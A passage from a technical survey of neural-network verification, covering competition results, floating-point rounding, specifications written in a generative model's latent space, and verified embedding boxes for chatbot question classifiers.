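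In Koller and colleagues' tests, the backward step reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on ACAS Xu and from 4,402 to 1,529 on the sentence benchmark. Each iteration took longer, but the slowest ACAS Xu proof or counterexample took 15.1 seconds instead of 32.5. The share of sentence problems solved within the time limit rose from 80.8 to 89.2 per cent. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN has a related feature that removes the parts of a subproblem that the verifier has already proved safe.

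The "latent space" in the paper's subtitle is the cube of possible values for the factors $\beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$, not a space of network representations or of input codes for a generator network. Each zonotope is a projection, or "shadow", of that cube. The verifier creates the cube for the calculation, with a coordinate for each generator of the input set and usually another for each unstable neuron. These coordinates have no learned meaning, so the method makes a specification easier to check but doesn't help anyone write one.

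### What the tools can solve

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew. The teams voted on the benchmarks, and those that at least half supported went into the regular track. This produced 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, and the organisers ran all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a perfect score in the regular track was 1,600.

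| Tool | Main method | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxations, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | Logical search with linear bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | Star sets (zonotopes with extra linear constraints) | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
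| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

Koller and colleagues develop the tool CORA. SobolBox's 1,122 "proofs" are unsound because they are based on samples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bounds, computed on graphics processors and combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues summarise the 2026 contest, which took place in Lisbon and again used standard file formats and rented machines.

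The 2025 results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the regular benchmarks show how size and input dimension affect what a tool can settle, whether by a proof or by a counterexample:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimension | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| cGAN (generated camera images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
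| Dist-shift (sheared digits) | 342,000 to 855,000 | 792 | 72 of 72 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each solved every cGAN problem, including those on the largest networks. The precondition in these problems limits one distance and four latent numbers to small ranges. Results on CIFAR-100 look worse partly because its creators removed the images that basic CROWN could already verify.

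MetaRoom scores high because its specifications concern a camera that moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The camera has one degree of freedom in each problem, so the pixels change together, but the precondition ignores this and gives every pixel its own lower and upper limit. Interval propagation loses information in the same way, but here the loss happens before the network has computed anything.

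Three of these benchmarks use latent codes or embeddings as inputs. Of the 21 cGAN specifications, the winner proved 9 and found counterexamples to 12. In dist-shift, a generative model distorts an image of a digit before it reaches the classifier. Three tools solved all 72 dist-shift problems, proving 65 and finding counterexamples to 7. The 792 inputs appear to be 784 fixed pixels and eight latent numbers.

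On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN proved 433 specifications and found counterexamples to 647, so the classifiers fail about 60 per cent of their specifications even though their developers trained them to be robust on regions of this kind. The classifiers have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which made exact answers possible within 20 seconds, but those answers apply to regions of the input space and may not hold for sentences.

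The extended track includes larger networks. The largest, VGGNet-16, is a 2014 image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of its specifications allow only a single pixel to change. The track also includes vision transformers, which are related to language models but process images. These have at most 76,000 parameters because their creators reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

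### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these methods prove statements about exact arithmetic, but computers round. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so just above 16,777,216 the representable numbers are 2 apart. In exact arithmetic, a network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number returns its input, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.9 for inputs between 0.9 and 1. The 32-bit program returns 0 for all these inputs because the sum rounds to 16,777,216.

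Trained networks seldom contain such weights, but smaller errors also matter. Jia and Rinard (2020), cited by George and colleagues, exploited rounding errors to refute claims of robustness. The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 twice to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, whereas adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network's output can depend on the machine that runs it.

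This affected the 2025 competition, where the organisers reran each reported counterexample on their own machine and found that some no longer violated the specification. They therefore published a second set of results that accepts a violation if it is within one millionth of the limit. In that set, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points, while incorrect results rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

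NNV's 19 disagreements are probably real. In the strict results for the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, NNV has 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN has 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems count as both proved and violated. The cause may be a statistical method that NNV can use for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. But the tolerant count can also be unfair to a verifier, since an output within a millionth of the limit may still satisfy the specification.

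TorchLean handles rounding by giving one definition of a network several exact meanings. Lean can interpret it over real numbers for a proof, over intervals for bounds, or over a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. Outside tools may supply bounds, but Lean accepts them only after checking them against that definition.

The bit-by-bit model is extremely slow. In a test with a neural controller, one refinement step took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean, roughly 80,000 times as long. For the 30 digit problems, George and colleagues used Lean's fast arithmetic instead, which its proof checker can't analyze. The proofs also don't cover code for graphics processors, so anyone who deploys a network on one has to assume or test that the hardware's computation matches the definition.

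## Preconditions written in the latent space of a generative model

The cGAN problems in the 2025 competition, with their five-number preconditions, come from a general method of describing a set of images. An engineer trains a decoder $g$ that turns a few numbers into an image, chooses a box $Z$ of codes, and attaches the decoder to the front of the network $f$. The specification becomes

$$\forall z \in Z : \; Q(z, f(g(z)))$$

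The verifier treats the decoder and the network as one larger network whose input is the code $z$. The guarantee covers every image that the decoder produces from $Z$.

The decoder stands in for the missing formula for real images. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that the decoder can also take positions and angles as inputs, which helps because many safety properties concern them.

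### A moving spot

Take a camera with five pixels in a row, numbered 1 to 5, pointed at a bright spot. If the spot is at position $z$, pixel $j$ has brightness

$$g_j(z) = \text{ReLU}(z - j + 1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(z - j) + \text{ReLU}(z - j - 1)$$

This equals 1 when the spot is exactly on the pixel and falls to 0 when it is one pixel away. A spot at 2 gives the image (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), a spot at 2.5 gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and a spot at 3 gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The first and last images differ by 1 in two pixels, so a ball around the first needs a radius of 1 to contain the last. In the latent space, the interval $2 \le z \le 3$ covers both images and those for every spot position in between. If $z$ is a camera angle, an interval can likewise describe "the same scene from another angle".

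Suppose a network estimates the spot's position as $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 4x_4 + 5x_5$. On this interval,

$$f(g(z)) = 2(3 - z) + 3(z - 2) = z$$

so the estimate is always right. The smallest box of pixel values around the same images lets pixels 2 and 3 vary independently. It therefore includes an image with no spot and an image with two, and $f$ ranges from 0 to 5 on it.

The latent code $z$ is also the correct answer, so the postcondition $|f(g(z)) - z| \le 0.1$ requires an accurate estimate without anyone having to define "position" in terms of pixels. This works only for quantities that the decoder takes as input.

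### What fewer dimensions buy and what the decoder costs

For the classifier with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound on the number of linear regions, $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, was $10^{3136}$. Now add a decoder with two latent variables and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The combined network has six hidden layers, because the decoder's linear output layer merges with the classifier's first layer, and the bound falls to

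$$100^{6 \times 2} = 10^{24}$$

Much of this gain is only in the bound, since the classifier's 200 neurons have only about $10^{60}$ combinations of states. The decoder's own layers also raise the bound, from $10^8$ for two inputs without a decoder to $10^{24}$. Checking $10^8$ regions would take 28 hours, and at the same speed $10^{24}$ would take about 30 trillion years. Each further latent variable multiplies the bound by $10^{12}$, so with five latent variables in total it is back at $10^{60}$.

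The decoder's layers also loosen the bounds that practical verifiers compute. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured this effect in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), using networks that classify photographs of faces by gender. They tried three decoders of increasing depth and, with each, ran 100 queries on whether the classification stays the same as the head flips from one side to the other. The FID score measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

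| Image size | Decoder | Activations to verify | FID | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | Tiny | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| 64 × 64 | Deep | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| 64 × 64 | ResNet-18 | 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| 128 × 128 | Tiny | 86,000 | 264 | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| 128 × 128 | Deep | 100,000 | 223 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| 128 × 128 | ResNet-18 | 475,000 | 124 | 0 | 21 | 79 |

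The decoder that produced the most realistic images yielded no proofs. Describing the real images more accurately therefore leaves more verification questions unanswered.

Adding a decoder can also make verification faster. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verified two networks that steer a simulated car from 5,120-pixel images. Their decoder has eight latent variables and made the network much deeper, but with it α,β-CROWN proved two safety properties in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 to 5.0 seconds when they limited each pixel directly. The two versions cover different sets of images, so the comparison only concerns speed.

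### A lane marker and a runway

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied the method to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. Two numbers describe a scene: the distance $d$ in metres and the angle $\theta$ between the car and the line. They collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator, reduced each to 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels, and trained a decoder to produce the image from $d$ and $\theta$. They trained the estimator separately on the same images. The specification requires

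$$|f(g(d, \theta)) - d| < 0.25$$

for every distance and angle in a chosen range. Serrano and colleagues describe this as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", meaning that it holds for the images the decoder can produce.

They divided the range into 400 cells, each about 13 centimetres by 0.6 degrees, and gave each cell to a solver that can handle smooth activation functions as well as ReLUs. The solver proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and could not decide the other 126. The run took 208 hours. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see where the estimator fails without looking at the picture. The failures occurred close to the marker at negative angles and about 3 metres away at positive ones.

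In a second experiment, they cut a gap of random width into the line in about half of the training images, and the decoder learned an extra, unlabelled coordinate for the gap. They also relaxed the tolerance to 0.5 metres. The solver proved the property for 89 of the 242 cells, found counterexamples in 88 and left 65 undecided. The trained network therefore failed in more than a third of the cells, even at this loose tolerance. The published range of distances is only 0.25 metres wide, so an estimator that always returned the middle value would have passed in every cell.

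A car or an aircraft acts on one image after another, and small errors can add up. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore verified a controller over a whole journey. (Sydney Katz is a different researcher from Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) The controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images from a camera on the wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

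They replaced the camera with the generator of a conditional GAN, which takes $p$, $\theta$ and two latent numbers as input. The latent numbers represent whatever else changes the image, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. They also trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the original, because most verifiers could not handle the original's architecture.

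The proof divides the aircraft's positions and headings into a grid of 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell and any latent code can produce. The equations of motion then determine which cells the aircraft might enter at the next time step. A starting cell is safe if no chain of steps from it leads off the runway. The latent code may change arbitrarily between steps, so the proof covers dashes that appear and vanish at random.

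Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. They could not prove this for some cells near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards, and from those it probably does leave the runway. They also proved that from any position on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

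This calculation loses precision because it handles the state and the steering separately. Under the lane-keeping rule $x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.5\hat{x}$ from the section on postconditions, if the estimate $\hat{x}$ is perfect and $x$ lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the next position lies between −0.45 and 0.45. Separate intervals for $x$ and $\hat{x}$ give −1.35 to 1.35, because they include cases where the car is at the right edge but the estimate places it at the left edge.

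Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this by making the equations of motion part of the network. They also join several time steps into one long network, so that the verifier rounds its results to grid cells less often. On the runway problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They then verified an emergency braking system whose generator produces 24 times as many pixel values. The older method could not prove any state safe there, but theirs could. They state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

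### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

A verifier can avoid the decoder if the latent space is part of the network it is checking. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach in a framework called AuditAI. The classifier and a generative model share an encoder $e$, which turns an image into a code, and the classifier's remaining layers $f_d$ turn the code into a label. The precondition allows chosen coordinates of the code to move by up to $\epsilon$ from their values for a given image, so the verifier has to check only $f_d$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also train the classifier to make these proofs succeed.

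The table gives the share of test images for which the bounds did not prove the correct label. A code coordinate has no natural unit, so values of $\epsilon$ can be compared only within a row.

| Task | What varies | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1.0$ | $\epsilon = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays | Codes within the class | 2% | 12% | 43% |
| Detecting eyeglasses | Pose of the face | 1% | 20% | 48% |
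| Detecting vegetation on towers | Clouds | 2% | 14% | 44% |

These proofs are easier to apply to new photographs than decoder-based ones. Anyone can encode a photograph and check whether its code lies in a verified box, whereas finding out whether a decoder can produce that photograph means solving a hard optimisation problem. But AuditAI's suggested check for users is looser. It averages the verified ranges over all the training images, widens the result by a standard deviation on each side, and tests only the coordinate of interest. A photograph can therefore pass even if its code lies outside every box the verifier examined.

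Hanspal and Lomuscio also start from an internal layer. They split the classifier into early layers, which compute features, and a task head, which computes the answer. After the early layers they add an *encoding head*, a small, exactly invertible network that turns features into a latent code. The verifier starts with a set of codes, applies the inverse to get the corresponding features, and passes these through the task head. A decoder helps train the latent space and turns counterexamples into pictures, but the proof does not use it.

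On the 64-by-64 face classifier, this method settled every question and proved 88 to 99 of every hundred, taking 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per proof on average. It also worked with larger classifiers, including ResNet-18, proving 92 to 96 of every hundred on traffic signs and 3D objects. The verifier had to handle only one to four activation layers, compared with eight to eleven when a decoder came first.

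In both methods, the early layers of the tested network help determine which images the guarantee covers. Suppose those layers map a photograph of a tilted stop sign to meaningless features. Its code is then far from the codes of other stop signs and outside the box, so the proof succeeds without covering the photograph. Preconditions inferred from a trained network have this problem. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers and the encoding head can together be regarded as a separate encoder, which makes the scheme equivalent to the usual one. This is only partly convincing, because a separately trained encoder also makes mistakes, but they are less likely to coincide with the classifier's.

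### Scenes that the decoder cannot produce

If dirt on the five-pixel camera's lens halves the brightness, a spot at position 3 gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), and the network estimates 1.5. The proof that the estimate is always right for the decoder's images is still valid, because the decoder never produces a dim spot.

Trained decoders have gaps like this. Katz and colleagues first tried to train their simplified generator directly as a GAN, and it learned to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline. This is *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that pass as real. A proof using this generator would have covered only a runway without dashes.

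A *recall* metric measures coverage. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce, and the metric counts how many training images have a match within a chosen distance. The generator trained by imitation did clearly better than the collapsed one. In its worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle than in the training image.

Recall cannot show that a generator misses a scene if the training images also lack it. Katz and colleagues took their training images from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator and left other weather and times of day to later work.

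*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, but notes in the approach's defense that an engineer can examine a counterexample and tell whether the tested network or the generative model is at fault. If verification succeeds, the engineer at least knows that the network is robust on a large class of inputs. Both points are right, but neither helps with scenes that the decoder cannot produce, because those scenes never appear as counterexamples for the engineer to examine.

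### Codes that give unrealistic images

Latent codes that produce unrealistic images do less harm, because they cause false alarms but don't invalidate a proof. Katz and colleagues found that codes near the edge of the latent square often gave images with artefacts, so they cut each latent number's range from ±1 to ±0.8. This removes 36 per cent of the square and could remove realistic images too, but they checked recall and found that it hardly changed.

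To find where the boundary lies, Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed online workers pairs of chest X-rays, one real and one generated, and collected 2,000 judgements for each value of $\epsilon$. Up to $\epsilon = 1.0$, the workers picked out the generated image about half the time, no better than chance. From $\epsilon = 4.0$ they were right more than 70 per cent of the time, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues advise against reporting guarantees for such ranges. Radiologists might have recognised the generated images at much smaller values of $\epsilon$.

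False alarms can also arise when the proof bypasses the decoder, because a counterexample is then only a latent code. Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded their counterexamples and ran the full classifier on the resulting pictures. Only 34 per cent of the counterexamples for faces still broke the specification, compared with 85 per cent for traffic signs and 70 per cent for clothing. A short search near each of the others raised these figures to 100 per cent for faces, 92 per cent for traffic signs and 96 per cent for clothing, so most of the alarms were at or near a real weakness.

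### Coordinates with more than one meaning

An interval of latent codes describes "the same sign from another angle" only if the coordinate that varies changes the angle but not the sign. If it also turns a "no right turn" sign into a "no U-turn" sign, the specification requires the wrong label for part of the interval. A network that classifies both signs correctly then fails verification, and one that confuses them may pass.

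A check by Bharadhwaj and colleagues provides some evidence of such mixing. They ran an independent pneumonia detector on 1,000 of their generated pneumonia X-rays at each of several values of $\epsilon$. Its accuracy was 85 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 75 per cent at $\epsilon = 2.0$. The detector presumably made some errors of its own, but the decline suggests that wider boxes contain more X-rays without clear signs of the disease, even though the postcondition requires the label "pneumonia" for every X-ray in the box.

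Training on labelled data helps each latent coordinate follow only one kind of change. Hanspal and Lomuscio trained particular coordinates to follow particular changes, then compared the response of the right coordinate with the largest response among the wrong ones. The two were about equal without this training, but the wrong coordinates responded much less with it. Keeping changes distinct was harder in larger latent spaces. Serrano and colleagues had to make their encoder very small, because otherwise changing the gap in the line also changed the viewpoint.

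Parameshwaran and Wang label whole regions of the latent space instead of single coordinates. They collect the codes of images that call for a particular action, such as a right turn, and take the smallest convex region containing them. This assumes that a code between those of two right-hand bends also decodes to a right-hand bend. They present this as a consequence of the construction, but nothing in the decoder's training ensures it. Their formula also selects the images by the output of the controller under test, whereas they describe the labels in the text as actions recorded in the simulator. The formula would exclude from the precondition an image of a right-hand bend on which the controller steers left.

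If a renderer replaces the trained decoder, the meaning of the inputs is known, because they are camera positions and angles by definition. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-dimensional scene reconstructed from photographs as a cloud of up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs. For a given range of camera positions and angles, it computes lower and upper limits for each pixel that are certain to contain every image the renderer could produce. However, the guarantee covers only the reconstructed scene, and limits on separate pixels again admit images like the one with two spots.

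### Decoder errors that change the answer

A decoder can cover every scene and still get each picture slightly wrong. Suppose the real five-pixel camera adds a faint glow of 0.02 to every pixel. A person wouldn't notice the glow, but the estimate rises by $0.02 \times (1+2+3+4+5) = 0.3$, three times the tolerance the verifier proved.

General measures of image quality don't rule this out. Serrano and colleagues report a similarity of 0.823 between real and decoded images, where 1 means identical, but this doesn't limit how much the estimator's output might change. Comparing the network's outputs on real and generated images is more informative. Katz and colleagues found similar errors on both, and similar paths along the runway from nine starting positions.

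Parameshwaran and Wang turn the comparison into an explicit assumption. For every image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the controller's outputs must satisfy

$$\|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

and they aim for an $\epsilon$ of about 1 per cent of the output. An assumption of this form allows a proof to carry over. If the estimate of a lane's position is within 0.25 metres on all generated images, and swapping a real image for its generated counterpart moves the estimate by at most 0.1 metres, then the error on the real image is at most 0.35 metres. But engineers can only measure $\epsilon$ on the images they have, so this step is a statistical one.

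A verifier could cover the decoder's errors directly by allowing every pixel of the generated image to change by up to some $\eta$:

$$P(x) \;:\; \|x - g(z)\|_\infty \le \eta \;\text{ for some } z \in Z$$

This precondition covers any real image within $\eta$ of a generated one, however the difference affects the network's output. Katz and colleagues propose combining changes to the latent variables with changes to the pixels in later work. Each pixel would then become an input again, so their runway problem would grow from 4 input dimensions to 132, and their digit classifier problem from 2 to 786.

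In a similar test, Bharadhwaj and colleagues took 1,000 images that AuditAI had certified at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and checked them against changes to the pixels themselves. They counted 96 as open to attack, but they used an incomplete verifier, so some of the 96 may be safe images that the verifier could not prove safe.

This problem does not arise when the deployed system includes the decoder, because the proof then covers the same decoder that the system runs. In semantic communication, a transmitter encodes an image as a short code and sends it by radio, and the receiver decodes it and passes the result to another network. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified the encoder, the decoder and the final network together against an attacker who adds noise to the transmission. They proved 44 per cent of 600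 robustness properties.

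## Regions drawn around the representations of example texts

A decoder can turn an interval of camera angles into a continuous series of images. Text has no equivalent, because no sentence lies halfway between "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee". Researchers verifying a text classifier therefore often define regions in the space of vectors that a network computes from sentences. A verifier can check the classifier's behavior over such a region, but it is hard to tell which sentences the region covers.

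### Why a sentence has no small ball

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's number in a fixed list. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 5,001 may be unrelated to token 5,000. A ball around a sentence's token numbers contains no other sentence if its radius is below 1, but at radius 1 it contains sentences in which every token has changed to an unrelated one.

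Counting the changed words doesn't help much either. Adding a single "no" reverses the meaning of the knee query. For this reason, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) avoided negation when they generated variants of medical questions in *NLP Verification*. "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" share only the word "a", but a chatbot that must admit to being a machine has to treat them alike.

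Another approach is to list the permitted changes. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable synonyms, the list describes $6^{20}$ sentences, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$. Several earlier methods that Casadio and colleagues survey put a box around the vectors of each word's synonyms and use interval bounds to cover all the combinations at once. Such a proof applies to sentences that can be written out, but only to word-for-word replacements. The list can also be wrong, since replacing "good" with "best" may change whether one sentence follows from another.

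### From vectors back to sentences

Cordeiro and colleagues use three functions to describe the problem. An embedding $e$ turns a real object, such as a sentence, into a vector. The network $f$ maps this vector to another vector, and an unembedding $u$ turns the result into an answer, such as a label. The component is $u \circ f \circ e$, and a larger program $s$ uses its answers.

Suppose the program is a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. Call this program property $\Psi$. It depends on a property $\Phi$ of the component, which is that it recognises every such question. A verifier can't check $\Phi$, because $\Phi$ is about questions. It can check a network property $\Xi$, for example that every vector in certain boxes gets the label "identity question". A complete proof needs three statements:

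$$\Xi(f)$$

$$\forall g : \; \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$$

$$\forall h : \; \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$

Neural network verifiers prove statements like $\Xi(f)$, and ordinary program verification can handle the step from $\Phi$ to $\Psi$. The step from $\Xi$ to $\Phi$ requires deriving a fact about sentences from a fact about vectors. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for proving this step the embedding gap. ACAS Xu's rescaled inputs are a small-scale example of this gap.

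Even for a yes-or-no input, the usual precondition includes values that represent neither answer. If $e$ encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, that precondition is $0 \le x \le 1$, which includes 0.97. The verifier could check 0 and 1 separately, but 20 such inputs would produce about a million combinations.

When $e$ only converts metres into numbers between 0 and 1, the Vehicle compiler can translate the specification automatically. For text, $e$ is itself a trained network, and the smallest one that Casadio and colleagues use has 22 million parameters. To get from $\Xi$ to $\Phi$, someone would have to prove that this network maps every possible identity question into one of the verified boxes.

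Like the balls around images, boxes include inputs that the classifier could never receive. They may also include the vectors of sentences with a different meaning, in which case a successful proof guarantees that the classifier gets those sentences wrong.

### Boxes around paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues verify small classifiers that could screen a chatbot's incoming questions for those that need a special reply. One of their two datasets, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 entries, and in half of them the user asks, or may be asking, whether they are talking to a machine. The other has 2,917 questions, including 1,417 medical ones that a chatbot might have to decline to answer.

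For each question in the class of interest, a program generates variants. It introduces typos, drops, repeats or reorders words, or asks a language model to rephrase the question. The encoder $e$ turns the question and its variants into vectors $x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(q)}$, and the box runs from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate:

$$l_j = \min_k x^{(k)}_j, \qquad h_j = \max_k x^{(k)}_j$$

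The precondition is that a vector lies in this box, and the postcondition is that the classifier gives it the original question's label.

An upright box can include a lot of empty space. Suppose three variants have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The smallest upright box around them is a square of area 4, and its corner (0, 2) is far from all three. Rotating the box's axes by 45 degrees shrinks it to a line segment through the points. Casadio and colleagues choose the rotation by singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. Their tool ANTONIO automates the construction. The convex hull of the points would be tighter, but computing it takes too long in many dimensions, and most verifiers accept only boxes.

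The classifiers are as small as those in the competition's safeNLP benchmark. The table compares the boxes with cubes of a fixed radius around each question. ERAN is an incomplete verifier that computes bounds, and Marabou is complete. The last column gives the share of newly generated variants that fall inside at least one region.

| Questions | Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Marabou, after robust training | New variants inside |
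|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cubes of radius 0.005 | 89% | – | – | 2% |
| Identity | Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0% | 2% | 18% | 38% |
| Identity | Boxes around word-level variants | 2% | 12% | 45% | 48% |
| Identity | One box for the whole class | 0% | – | – | 51% |
| Medical | Cubes of radius 0.005 | 98% | – | – | 0.1% |
| Medical | Cubes of radius 0.05 | 5% | 38% | 63% | 28% |
| Medical | Boxes around rephrasings | 50% | 62% | 82% | 29% |
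| Medical | One box for the whole class | 0% | – | – | 37% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but almost useless, because only ten of 11,209 new variants of the medical questions fell inside any of them. Casadio and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the share of new variants that fall inside the regions alongside the share of proofs, and the results in the table support this.

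The boxes do better than the larger cubes, and their size doesn't explain this. For the identity questions, the average box has about the same volume as a cube of radius 0.05. For the medical questions, it has 200 times the volume of that cube, yet Marabou proves a larger share of the boxes. A box that follows the variants apparently avoids directions in which the classifier's answer changes.

Robust training also raises the share of boxes that can be proved. At each step, the training algorithm searches a box for the point where the classifier does worst and trains on that point. Just adding the rephrasings to the training data lowered the share of medical boxes that Marabou proved from 62 to 38 per cent. On the robustly trained medical classifier, Marabou proved 82 per cent of the boxes and α,β-CROWN proved 88 per cent. Both tools are complete, so Marabou presumably ran out of time on the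 extra boxes that α,β-CROWN proved.

### What the verified boxes cover

The figure of 48 per cent for identity questions covers only light edits of the questions that produced the boxes. These edits add typos, drop or repeat words, or change the tense or word order. They include no rephrasings and no questions from new users. More than half still fall outside every box, so the step from $\Xi$ to $\Phi$ fails even for questions with a typo.

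The 48 per cent also includes variants in boxes that Marabou couldn't verify. After robust training, it verified 45 per cent of the boxes. If those boxes contain a proportional share of the variants, about 22 per cent of the variants have a guarantee. The true share could be higher or lower, because boxes overlap and the larger ones probably both contain more variants and are harder to verify.

The guarantee adds little for any particular question. To check whether a new question lies in a verified box, the system must first compute its vector, and it can then run such a small classifier on that vector in almost no time. The proof is useful only as a guarantee about future questions, and nobody can list the ones it covers.

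Because these specifications cover only one class, a classifier that labels everything an identity question satisfies them all. Robust training made the classifiers apply this label more readily. With the smallest encoder, the share of identity questions that the classifier caught rose from 91 to 99 per cent, but the share of flagged inputs that were identity questions fell from 96 to 85 per cent. With the largest encoder, that second share was only 60 per cent. Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms in exchange for missing fewer identity questions, which is reasonable if the law requires disclosure. But the proofs should be reported with a count of the false alarms.

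### Paraphrases that change the meaning

The construction assumes that every variant means the same as the original, but language models sometimes produce variants that don't. Vicuna, for example, rephrased a question about whether the user was chatting to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask about identity. It also turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

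Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings for each dataset. For the identity questions, one judged that 20 per cent no longer deserved the original label, and the other said 24 per cent. Vicuna produced five rephrasings per question. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of changing the label, all five would keep the label $0.8^5 = 33$ per cent of the time, so two-thirds of the boxes would enclose a sentence with the wrong meaning. At 24 per cent, three-quarters would. Errors probably cluster on the harder questions, which would lower these figures. The medical rephrasings were better. One annotator judged 4 per cent wrong and the other judged none wrong, though one of them was unsure about 26 per cent.

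The annotators often disagreed about which variants had changed label. Across both datasets and all kinds of variant, their agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. So even the people who supply the labels don't share a definition of an identity question, at least for borderline cases.

Casadio and colleagues filter the variants by *cosine similarity*, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They discard any variant whose similarity to the original is 0.6 or less. This removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of identity questions with the smallest encoder, but only 18 per cent with the largest. The filter relies on the same encoder whose accuracy is in doubt, so a variant passes if the encoder wrongly places it near the original.

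Even with perfect paraphrases, a sentence of another class might land in a box. Casadio and colleagues therefore define an *embedding error*, the percentage of boxes that contain at least one known sentence of another class. This measure can reveal a bad box, but it can't show that a box is free of such sentences, because it covers only the sentences the researchers try. How much an error matters depends on which class the box is meant to contain. A harmless request in a box meant for dangerous ones is needlessly refused, whereas verifying a box meant for safe requests also proves that the classifier will let through any dangerous request inside it.

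### Guardrail classifiers and the worst corner

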